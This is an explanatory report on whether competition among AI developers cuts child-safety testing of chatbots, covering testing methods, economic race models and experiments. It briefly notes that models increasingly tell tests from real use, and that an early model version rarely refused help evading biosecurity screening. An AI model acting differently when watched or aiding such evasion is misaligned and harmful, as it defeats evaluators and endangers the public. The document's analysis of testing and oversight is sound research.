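# Competition between AI developers, safety testing and the protection of children

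## The claims, and how a consumer chatbot is tested

AI chatbots are programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Character.AI and other companies compete for users, many of whom are children. Critics say this competition leads companies to release chatbots before testing them properly, and that children bear much of the harm. Companies and some policy analysts answer that compulsory tests and age rules would slow releases and deprive people of useful products. In October 2026 the dispute was over OpenAI's ChatGPT. On 7 October OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on two new models. One test measured whether a model encourages users under 18 to depend on it emotionally. Luna, the model for people who do not pay, scored 0.734, compared with 0.927 for the model it replaced (higher is better), according to 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了*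 (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. On 8 October OpenAI began moving free users to Luna, and Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reported that Common Sense Media had tested OpenAI's version for teenagers and found failures in five areas. Common Sense Media is a US non-profit that reviews media for parents and campaigns on child safety.

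Most American teenagers now use chatbots. The newest national figures come from *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), a report by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute based on a representative survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. It found that 77% of teenagers had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly. Nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot, although the most popular ones set a minimum age of 13. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in autumn 2025. In that survey, 64% used chatbots, and about three in ten of all teenagers used them daily. British use is similar, at 56% for ages 8 to 17 and 66% for ages 16 and 17, according to Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation*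 (2026).

Estimates of emotional use vary much more, probably because the questions differ. McClain and colleagues found that 12% of teenagers had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found that 11% of 8- to 17-year-olds had used AI as someone to talk to or as a friend. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, asked 5,500 American students aged 9 to 17 a broader question. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or in moments of stress, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Students who turned to AI in distress also reported worse mental health, though JED's head of research cautioned that the distress may have come first.

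### Three claims

The dispute contains three claims, and people on both sides tend to argue as if one settled the others:

- Competition makes companies test less than they otherwise would.
- Testing delays a release by long enough to matter commercially.
- Protecting children reduces innovation, so that fewer useful products reach people, or reach them later.

Critics of the industry make the claim about competition, while companies and sympathetic analysts make the claims about delay and innovation. IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, reported in September 2025 that the White House had resisted rules on AI for fear of stifling innovation.

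Not all child-safety advocates blame competition, however. In *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, Torney (2025) spoke for Common Sense Media before a US Senate subcommittee and compared chatbots with toys and medicines, which companies may not sell to children untested. He described companies as motivated by profit from engagement, because they earn more the longer a teenager stays in the conversation. A company without rivals would have the same motive.

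Any of the three claims can be true while the other two are false. Rivalry might cut testing even where delay costs little, because managers overestimate how much they would lose by launching late, or because the company moves its testers to the next product. Delay might cost a company a great deal of money without changing its tests, if it fears lawsuits more than losing users. An age limit could keep a good tutoring program from twelve-year-olds even if there were only one seller and its tests took an afternoon. The one link between the claims is that competition can shorten tests through pressure to launch sooner only if managers believe, rightly or wrongly, that delay is expensive.

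### How a company tests a chatbot

Safety testing means checking how a model or product behaves, before or after release, to find and fix harmful behaviour. The model is the trained network that produces the replies. The product is the model plus filters, age estimates, parental controls and anything else the company builds around it, so testing the model can give different results from testing the product. Most of the examples below come from the system cards (safety reports) that OpenAI publishes with its models. These are the company's account of its own work, not an audit.

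**Automated evaluations.** An evaluation is a repeatable test on a fixed set of prompts. The company runs the model on every prompt, a grader marks each reply as acceptable or not, and the score is the share that pass. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on prompts that resemble real conversations earlier models had handled poorly. Six sets concern users under 18: sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, self-harm, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. Astra outscored its predecessor on all six. Because the prompts are deliberately hard, OpenAI warns against reading the scores as failure rates in ordinary use. By that reasoning, Luna's score of 0.734 does not mean that about a quarter of its conversations with teenagers go wrong.

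Once staff have written the prompts and marking rules, the company can repeat this step on each new version using little besides computing. The tests miss any problem that nobody thought to write a prompt for. In autumn 2025 OpenAI published scores from new tests of emotional reliance and mental health. The August version of GPT-5, which people had been using for weeks, scored 0.507 on emotional reliance and 0.273 on mental health, and the October version scored 0.976 and 0.926. OpenAI runs its safety tests with the model at its lowest level of reasoning, because most people use it that way, so the slower settings are less well tested.

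A newer difficulty is that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the reasons why reliable testing before release has become harder. That discussion concerns dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models. Whether models also behave better towards a teenager invented for a test than towards a real one is a separate question.

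In **red teaming**, people or programs deliberately try to make the model misbehave. This mainly takes staff when people do it and computing power when it is automated. OpenAI's automated attackers read the model's answers and change their approach over several turns, and the model passes only if it withholds harmful help in all *n* attempts. This standard is severe, because even if each attempt independently had only a 1% chance of success, the model would pass a test of 100 attempts with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. Red teaming can miss harm that occurs without an attacker, such as harm to a lonely fourteen-year-old who talks to a chatbot every night.

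**Long conversations with a simulated minor.** A tester or a second model poses as a child and has a long conversation with the chatbot. Length matters because the danger may lie in the whole exchange. OpenAI notes that in the hardest conversations about self-harm and violence, no single message typically reveals the user's intent. Length also matters, according to Torney, because a growing conversation pushes the safety instructions out of the model's working memory, which weakens the protections.

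This testing requires computing power to produce the conversations, and staff to invent plausible children and read the transcripts. A program can generate a month's worth of chat in much less than a month. But a simulated child cannot become dependent on the chatbot, so the test measures the chatbot's replies, not their effect on a real child. It can also miss children whom the product treats as adults. OpenAI ran its under-18 evaluations with its under-18 protections switched on, and those protections apply to users whom the company knows or predicts to be minors. If an eleven-year-old enters a false birth year and the age estimate fails to identify them as a minor, they get the adult product.

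**Expert review.** Specialists examine the model in their own field, which takes time and scarce staff. The clearest recent timetable comes from *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity group SecureBio, which reviewed OpenAI's newest model. SecureBio got access on 26 October, gave preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model to the public on 17 November. SecureBio found that an early version with its outer filters off rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening meant to stop biological misuse. In response, OpenAI supplied a new version, which refused every such request in the test. Experts can still miss faults outside their field, or faults introduced by late changes to the model. For child safety, the relevant experts would include adolescent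 psychiatrists and psychologists. Common Sense Media worked with a mental health laboratory at Stanford Medicine, though as an outsider and on products that children could already use.

In a **limited release**, the company gives the product to a small group before everyone else. OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models this way in June 2026, after "multiple weeks" of attacking and hardening its own safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). With Astra, OpenAI planned to give the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers first. A limited release mainly requires extra calendar time. Its weakness is the choice of group, because people picked to test cybersecurity tools can tell a company very little about thirteen-year-olds.

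After a chatbot launches, its developer can monitor conversations as they happen using classifiers, which are programs that sort content into categories. In 2025 OpenAI described classifiers for text, images and audio, and a router that sends messages showing acute distress to a model that reasons before it answers. Monitoring requires computing and staff for as long as the product exists, but it doesn't delay release, which makes it attractive to a company that wants to launch quickly. It addresses harm that has already begun, and it may miss a gradual slide into dependence in which each message looks harmless.

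The steps therefore add different amounts of delay. More computers will speed up automated evaluations, but they won't shorten the time a psychiatrist needs to read or a preview group needs to use the model. A company that finds a serious fault also needs time to change the model and test it again. "Mandatory testing" could mean a rule that requires only automated evaluations, which would probably delay a release by days, or one that requires outside review and a staged release, which could delay it by weeks.

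### Catastrophic risks and risks to children

Catastrophic-risk testing checks whether a model could help with mass-casualty weapons or serious cyberattacks, and whether people could lose control of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) divides this work into biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Child-safety testing checks how a product treats users who are, or appear to be, under 18.

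Tests for catastrophic risk and tests for child safety share little beyond the model. A biosecurity tester wants to know what a capable adult could extract, and so asks for versions with the safeguards removed, as SecureBio did. A child-safety tester wants to know what happens to a young person using the ordinary product, so the safeguards stay on. The standards also differ. OpenAI's framework for catastrophic risks sets capability thresholds called High and Critical. When Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity, the company had to add protections even for use by its own staff. For teenagers, OpenAI has a set of principles, beginning with a commitment to put their safety first even when it conflicts with other goals. It trains models towards such aims and scores their replies. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) quotes the company as saying that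 it added new under-18 evaluations in August 2026.

Results can move in opposite directions within a single release. According to 华尔街见闻, the October report on Sol and Luna left the ratings for biological and cyber risk unchanged. Both models resisted multi-turn attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol had, but their scores on self-harm, gore and sexual content fell. Cutting a week from a biosecurity review therefore doesn't prove that a company neglected children's safety, or vice versa. A general rush could weaken both kinds of work, since they share a budget and a launch date, but that would have to be shown.

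### What would show under-testing

Under-testing means releasing a product with less testing than would be worth its cost if harm to everyone, and not only to the company, were counted. It can happen even without competition. Suppose one more week of testing would cost a company $2 million in staff, computing and postponed sales, but would save it $1 million in lawsuits and lost reputation and spare families harm worth $5 million. The company has reason to skip the week, although the week is worth $6 million to everyone together. The cause is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the company whose decision causes it.

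Now suppose that the week of testing would save the company $3 million. Without rivals, it would run the tests. If a rival would use that week to take $4 million of its business, the company will skip the tests, and this time competition has caused the under-testing. The $4 million would be a loss to the company, but for society it is mostly a transfer from one company to another, so it does not reduce the value of the testing to society.

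Establishing the claim about competition would require comparing what a company did with what it would have done with the same product if it had no rivals, which nobody can observe. Luna's case also shows how failing to run a test can be confused with releasing a model despite the result. OpenAI ran the under-18 test, got a lower score, published it and released the model. A critic may object to that decision, but any fault was in how OpenAI acted on the result, since it did run the test.

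The available evidence approaches the comparison from different sides:

| Evidence | How close it comes |
|---|---|
| Economic models | They make exactly this comparison, for imaginary companies whose behaviour depends on the modeller's assumptions. |
| Laboratory experiments | Experimenters can vary the rivalry and watch real people choose, but for small stakes and outside any company. |
| Testimony from employees and witnesses | It concerns real launches, such as OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in 2024. What would have happened without rivals is the witness's judgement. |
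| Company records | They can preserve a manager's reasons at the time. A document that ties a cut in testing to a rival's launch would come closer than anything else from inside a company. |
| Outside tests of released products | They show that a product fails, and leave open whether the company missed the fault, knew of it or was in a hurry. |
| Companies' costs from testing, delay and age limits | They bear on the claims about delay and innovation, and only indirectly on competition. |
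| Studies of other industries | Some can compare real firms under more and less rivalry, but the products are not chatbots. |
| The record of recent laws | It allows a before-and-after comparison for chatbots themselves. What changes is the rule, while the rivals stay. |

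## What economic models say about racing and testing

Suppose one more week of testing would prevent $10 million of expected harm from a company's chatbot (the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, then added up). The week would cost the company $6 million, of which $5 million is business that moves to a rival whose product is already out and $1 million is wages, computing and sales that no company makes. The $5 million is a transfer to the rival, so society loses only $1 million to avoid $10 million of harm.

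The company pays the full $6 million but saves only the part of the harm it would have borne itself, through court awards, lost customers or a damaged reputation. The rest is an externality, so the company will run the test alone only if it would bear more than 60% of the harm. If the rival also waits, the company doesn't lose the $5 million, so it will run the test if it would bear more than 10% of the harm.

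Coordination matters between those two figures. For two identical companies that each bear 30% of the harm from their own product, the table shows what one of them gains or loses compared with neither testing.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests** | +$2m | −$3m |
| **Company skips the test** | +$5m | 0 |

Both companies are better off if both test than if neither does. But each is $3 million better off skipping its own test, whatever the other does, so trust alone doesn't help. A rule requiring both to test would solve the problem. So would making each company liable for more than 60% of the harm, even without an agreement between them. If the companies bear less than 10% of the harm, both prefer that neither tests, and the pressure to test has to come from outside the industry.

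The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of the same loss of market share but gives no figures. Formal models use assumptions about what the companies are competing for and who suffers when something goes wrong, instead of the invented dollar figures.

### A race with one winner

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined *n* teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so more safety means a lower score, and the highest score wins. When *µ* is large, capability counts for more than risk-taking. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. Here *e* stands for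 enmity. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it finds losing as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level *s*. A team that lowers *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to a team whose AI works. But it also raises the risk of disaster by *ε* when it wins, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero once *µ* reaches *en*.

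Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
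| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams and extra teams make matters worse, as one would expect. Less obviously, so does making capabilities public, because the leading team can then see how close the runner-up is, and if the gap is small it drops precautions to stay ahead.

Even in this very simple model, more competition tends to reduce safety but does not always do so. Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. At *µ* = 5 and enmity 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Public information can also be safer than private information when *µ* and enmity are both low.

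### What cooperation would take

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, started from ordinary product markets in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Companies in most industries test their products because customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages and regulators step in. They argued that these incentives are weaker for AI, and that competition can then push spending on safety below the level the companies themselves would prefer. They call this a collective action problem because everyone would gain if all cooperated, but each gains by not cooperating.

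"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" lists five conditions under which companies are more likely to cooperate. Most have a counterpart in the table of dollar payoffs, and the table's figures are in parentheses here. Cooperation is more likely if companies trust one another, if joint restraint pays well ($2 million each), if a company that tests alone loses little ($3 million), if a company that cheats gains little ($5 million instead of $2 million), and if every company suffers when they all cheat. The paper's proposed remedies include joint safety research, outside oversight of development, and rewards for keeping to standards.

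The argument depends on an advantage to going first, which Askell and colleagues admit may not exist. A company that enters later can copy the leader's research and learn from its customers, and some of the business research they cite found that latecomers often do better. Without the $5 million in the opening example, a company's threshold is 10% whether or not it has a rival. Askell and colleagues also assume that companies care only about profit. They don't believe this and call it a kind of worst case, and they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

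### The models of 2026

The newer models mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn assumed that each company divides its resources between speed and safety. In their model, when the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

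Companies race once there are more than a critical number of them, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe caused by a rival hurts a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. The critical number also matters for policy. When few companies are racing, giving each of them more resources can lower the risk, because they spend part of the money on safety. In that case, a cap on computing power could do harm.

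Companies in real markets can also watch one another and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two companies that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause (0) to a full race (1), while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate *g* between 0 and 1. Once the leader's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster may strike that ends both companies' profits. A company's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. The outcome depends on how a single measure of the danger, the effective hazard, compares with two cutoffs:

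- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium (neither company gains by changing course alone), and keeping level with safety knowledge for good is not.
- From there up to (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and restraint are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing without limit is no longer an equilibrium, and restraint still is.

The middle range is (1 − *g*)*β* wide, so it exists only because each company's progress takes business from the other. In the opening example, the lost $5 million creates the same kind of range, between 10% and 60%. Inside this range both companies prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about by slowing down against a rival that always races. In one numerical illustration, a leader that tries this earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. This difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep the race going.

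Restraint can hold here without a contract, unlike in the table of payoffs, because a company that sees its rival speed up can respond by racing. But if companies can hide new models until they deploy them, one that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts, and for moderate risks restraint fails once the delay is long enough. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh studied companies that cannot restart once they stop. If news of a stop travels too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither company ever stops. Faster news can also do harm when trust is moderate, because each company may then prefer to wait until the other has stopped.

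This is compatible with the 2013 finding that information is dangerous, because information has a different use in each model. Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once, so they can use knowledge of a rival's capability only to judge how hard they must race. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can use information to check whether a rival has kept its side of a bargain. Publishing what a model can do may therefore encourage a race, while publishing how long a company tested it may discourage one. Some announcements do both. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), a lab publishes proof of a danger, which makes haste look riskier to a rival but also suggests that the lab has made progress worth catching up with. I expect child-safety results to encourage racing less, because a report that a chatbot encourages dependence reveals little about technical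 progress.

Only one of these models quantifies the race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much danger a month of delay must remove before a lab accepts the delay, and he calls this amount the lab's hurdle. In the opening example, the week of testing costs the company $6 million, including the business it could lose. Because the company bears only a third of the harm, it will run the test alone only if the week prevents more than $18 million of harm. This hurdle would fall to $3 million if the company could not lose business, to $6 million if it bore all the harm, and to $1 million with both changes. The possible loss of business therefore multiplies the hurdle by six, and bearing only a third of the harm multiplies it by three.

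Gan's three labs compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all of them. Each chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. He measures the hurdle as a reduction in accumulated risk:

| Situation | Hurdle for one more month of delay |
|---|---|
| Labs race | 8.3% |
| Labs race, but each counts all the risk its own research adds | 2.75% |
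| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.75% |
| One rule sets the same research share for every lab | 0.25% |

Gan took the pace and risk of the race from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Gan then set the strength of competition in his model so that the labs would choose that pace. He presents the result as an illustration of how strong competition would have to be to explain such a race. Under the common rule, the labs take 69 months and the probability of catastrophe is 6%. If he starts from a 25% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%, the racing hurdle drops to 1.7%, and competition explains on average 44% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule,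 down from 65%.

If one lab alone slows to the pace of the common rule in this model, its rivals cut research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the industry gets 27% of the reduction in risk that the rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita is more hopeful about such commitments. According to UChicago News, his model implies that competitors should slow down when one company convincingly promises to. Gan finds that the response depends on the size of the prize.

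Gan also considered the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and outside audits but doesn't limit their speed. In his model, raising each lab's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power reduced the risk from 75% to 54%. The risk would have fallen further if the labs had not responded by racing faster. A rule that requires tests of chatbots could have a similar side effect if companies make up the lost time elsewhere. But Gan sets the amount of safety work himself, so his model provides no evidence that competition reduces testing.

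The models disagree about whether greater danger restrains a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it does, once the danger is high enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that it does not. If a catastrophe hurts every competitor equally, whoever causes it, the harm counts equally against deploying and waiting, so it does not affect the choice. The models differ because they make different assumptions about waiting. Tan's competitors expect their rival to deploy anyway and second place to be worth almost nothing, whereas the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model can reduce the danger by pausing.

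### Releasing first and testing later

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) has the model closest to a consumer launch. Two companies each have a product that may be unsafe. A company can release its product at once, and the market finds out whether it is safe, or it can spend a first period on beta testing (private trials before release), which catches an unsafe product with some probability. The company pays for only part of any harm its product causes. If it releases a safe product one period before its rival, it keeps more than half of the market afterwards.

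In this model, a modest change in the advantage of launching first can decide whether any testing happens. Suppose a product has a 20% chance of being unsafe, in which case the company would have to pay 4.5 times one period's profit. Releasing it untested then loses a tenth of a period's profit on average (0.8 − 0.2 × 4.5 = −0.1). Suppose also that the test is perfect, that later profits count as much as early ones, and that the correlation between the two products' safety is 0.5. The companies would earn the most together if both tested. But if the first to launch would keep 70% of the market, both release untested products. At 60%, either both release or both wait to test, depending on what each expects of the other, and the authors attribute the hasty outcome to fear of missing out. At 55%, both wait to test.

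Competition can also make companies too slow to release products. If the products are very similar and the tests are poor, each company would like its rival to release first and discover the faults. Fewer companies then release than would maximize their combined profit.

Choi and colleagues also calculate that a company without rivals should pay *D*/(1 + *C*), where *D* is the total harm and *C* is the benefit to customers for each dollar of profit. If customers gain $3 for every dollar of profit, the company should pay for a quarter of the harm. Since the company collects only part of the good its product does, making it pay for all the harm would keep some worthwhile products off the market. This is a serious version of the industry's argument about innovation. When there is a rival, though, even the right level of liability may not be enough, because launching first is still an advantage.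 Choi and colleagues think direct rules based on risk assessment may then be justified.

### When competition raises testing

In a talk summarized in *Responsible AI development as a collective action problem*, Askell asks why races to cut safety aren't more common in other markets. Part of the answer is that customers can leave. In the opening example, suppose parents can see which chatbot its maker has tested. If $5 million of business moves to the tested product, that offsets the business lost by launching late, and the share of the harm the company must bear before it will test falls from 60% back to 10%. If more than $6 million moves, the company runs the test even if it bears none of the harm. Competition causes the test in that case, because a company without rivals, whose customers have nowhere else to go, would still have to bear 10% of the harm before it would test.

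Askell and colleagues report the standard result that companies invest the right amount in safety if markets work well and everyone knows how much harm to expect from a product. Harm to people who aren't customers is a separate problem, because they can't put pressure on a company by refusing to buy its product.

Business customers may come closer to the ideal than families do. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a customer service chatbot. The agencies bear the cost when the chatbot misbehaves, so they are willing to pay the supplier for extra safety training, even though the supplier, by assumption, has no liability and no reputation to lose.

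When customers can't judge a product's safety themselves, they can partly rely on the company's reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reviews research on product liability and finds that reputation often brings companies' care closer to the efficient level, but that it works less well when there are more companies or their products are more alike. So competition gives customers alternatives, but it can also weaken a company's reason to protect its reputation. Heavier liability sometimes has little or no effect on product safety, and innovation doesn't simply fall as liability rises.

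### Harm to a customer's child

Most of the race models assume a disaster that strikes every competitor. A chatbot that encourages a fourteen-year-old to harm herself injures one child and her family, while the rival company loses nothing and may gain customers. Tan's cancellation therefore doesn't apply, because a company that waits does avoid the harm its own product would have caused. Liability is also more practical than for a catastrophe, since the company, the family and the courts all still exist afterwards. But the companies don't share the danger that lets competitors restrain each other in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The nearest equivalent is a scandal that damages the whole industry or brings new laws.

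The single prize doesn't fit well either, because companies keep releasing new versions of their chatbots and several products share the market. Choi and colleagues more realistically assume that whoever launches first gets a larger share. They point out that companies improve their models with data from users, and that people are reluctant to leave a system that has learned their habits. Both effects could be strong for a companion chatbot that remembers months of a teenager's confidences. How much a company loses by launching a week later would have to be measured, since the $5 million in the opening example is only an assumption.

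Choi and colleagues also assume that release reveals whether a product is safe, and that a company can then withdraw it and prevent further damage. A chatbot is easy to change after launch, but the company may learn that it is unsafe from injuries to children, and monitoring can miss harm that builds up slowly. The harm from growing emotional dependence can be delayed, spread out and hard to trace, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm has any of these features.

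Parents also can't easily reward the safer product, because they rarely see the conversations, and the child often chooses the chatbot and pays nothing for it. The child may even like a harmful feature, such as constant flattery. A school that buys a tutoring program is much more like the travel agencies, since it can demand test results, compare suppliers and refuse to pay. Competition might therefore make products sold to schools safer while doing little to improve the safety of free accounts.

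The problem is in one respect easier to solve than the race to AGI, because a common rule on frontier research has to reach rivals in other countries, while a national law on chatbots for children can bind every company that offers them in the country. A company that waits for its tests then need not lose customers there to a rival that skips them. Such a law does less to address the profit from engagement that Torney described. In the opening example, if teenagers used a safer product less, the lost revenue would add to the $1 million real loss.

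## Laboratory experiments on racing and risk

Experiments let researchers observe how competitors behave instead of assuming it, as modellers must. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned a theoretical model of an AI race into a two-player game. They recruited players online, paired them at random and asked each to act for a company racing a rival to develop a technology.

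In every round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players could not plan around a known final round.

Unsafe development also paid more in each round. If both players chose Safe, each got 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If one chose Safe and the other Unsafe, the Safe player got 0.6 and the Unsafe player 2.4. The player who was ahead at the end won another 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

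However, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. Under the 60% cap, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser kept the small payments from each round.

The formulas in the paper give these average earnings for players who never change their choice:

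| Cap on the risk | Both Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1.18 | £0.11 | £2.19 | £1.22 |
| 60% | £1.18 | £0.11 | £0.97 | £0.54 |
| 90% | £1.18 | £0.11 | £0.24 | £0.14 |

Under the 10% cap, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does. Under the two higher caps, a player earns more by matching the rival's choice, so either racing or restraint can persist, as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

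### The predictions failed

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. The results didn't support their hypotheses. Players didn't choose Safe more often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, and their taste for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, didn't predict what they did in the race.

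The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions made by 338 people from the second round onwards. Players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time under the 60% cap and 56.4% under the 90% cap. This is surprising because under the 90% cap two players who always race earn 14 pence each instead of £1.18.

The researchers added the 10% cap later, after seeing that people did not behave as their model had predicted. Players under this cap chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, and the difference from the other groups was barely statistically significant. But 69% of these players were South African, compared with 23% under the 60% cap and 43% under the 90% cap. The cap has no significant effect in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

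### What the players seemed to respond to

After the planned tests, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the fullest regression, the coefficient for the opponent's last choice is 0.607 (*p* = 0.002, meaning that chance alone would produce a result this strong about twice in a thousand tries). Raising *e* to this power gives an odds ratio of 1.83, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 2.7. This estimate is for a player who had just chosen Safe and was in an average position in the race. If such a player would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time, the probability after an Unsafe choice by the opponent would be about 65%.

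The evidence on falling behind is much weaker. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe (coefficient −0.296, *p* = 0.048). When the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice, the coefficient is −0.238 and not significant (*p* = 0.113). For a player who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect reverses, and a lead was associated with slightly more Unsafe choices. Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers on average, as expected in a game where Unsafe is faster.

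The paper's title, "Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development", is therefore stronger than its evidence. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that the regressions show associations, not causes. Research on other contests doesn't settle whether falling behind makes people take more risks. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) reports Taylor's finding that when mutual fund managers had interim reviews, the leaders took more risk and those who were behind took less.

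Exploratory results deserve less weight than preregistered ones because researchers can try many variables and combinations, and some will look significant by chance. In 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist, the chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05 is 64%, so a *p*-value of 0.048 from such a search is weak evidence. The opponent effect is better supported because it is positive in every version of the regression, but its size is uncertain. In the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered, which gives each pair its own baseline, the coefficient falls to 0.282 (*p* = 0.057) and the odds ratio to 1.33.

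Imitation is hard to isolate because the players influence each other. A player who habitually chooses Unsafe may provoke the opponent into doing the same, in which case the opponent's latest choice partly reflects the player's own habit. An experimenter could avoid this problem by secretly replacing the opponent with a program that chooses at random.

### Language models in the same race

A team that includes both researchers then had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the game, each against a copy of itself (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*). In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 73% to 83% for Google's three Gemini models. The people in the original experiment chose it 56% of the time.

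GPT-5.4-nano came within two points of the human average but played differently. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each choice from five facts about the state of the game. The opponent's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was much closer to people, at 51%, although it chose Unsafe far less often.

People also varied more than Claude Opus 5. When the researchers sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns, they found all eleven among the human players, while every game by Opus fell into one of two. Opus chose Unsafe almost every time under the 10% cap and almost never under the 90% cap, which is closer to theory than the human players' choices were. Fernández Domingos and Han had built a simulation in which players copy strategies that earn more. At its main setting, it predicts 99% Unsafe choices under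 the 10% cap, 98% under the 60% cap and 2% under the 90% cap. Its predictions come near the human averages only if players copy success very weakly and often switch at random.

Language models are unreliable substitutes for managers in experiments like this because an experimenter could get almost any result by changing the instructions. Pham and colleagues told some models that they represented a cautious executive and others that they represented a bold one. Replacing the most cautious description with the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model.

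It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers ran thorough comprehension tests only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It answered 97.4% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22.2% of questions about how a move would change the state of the race.

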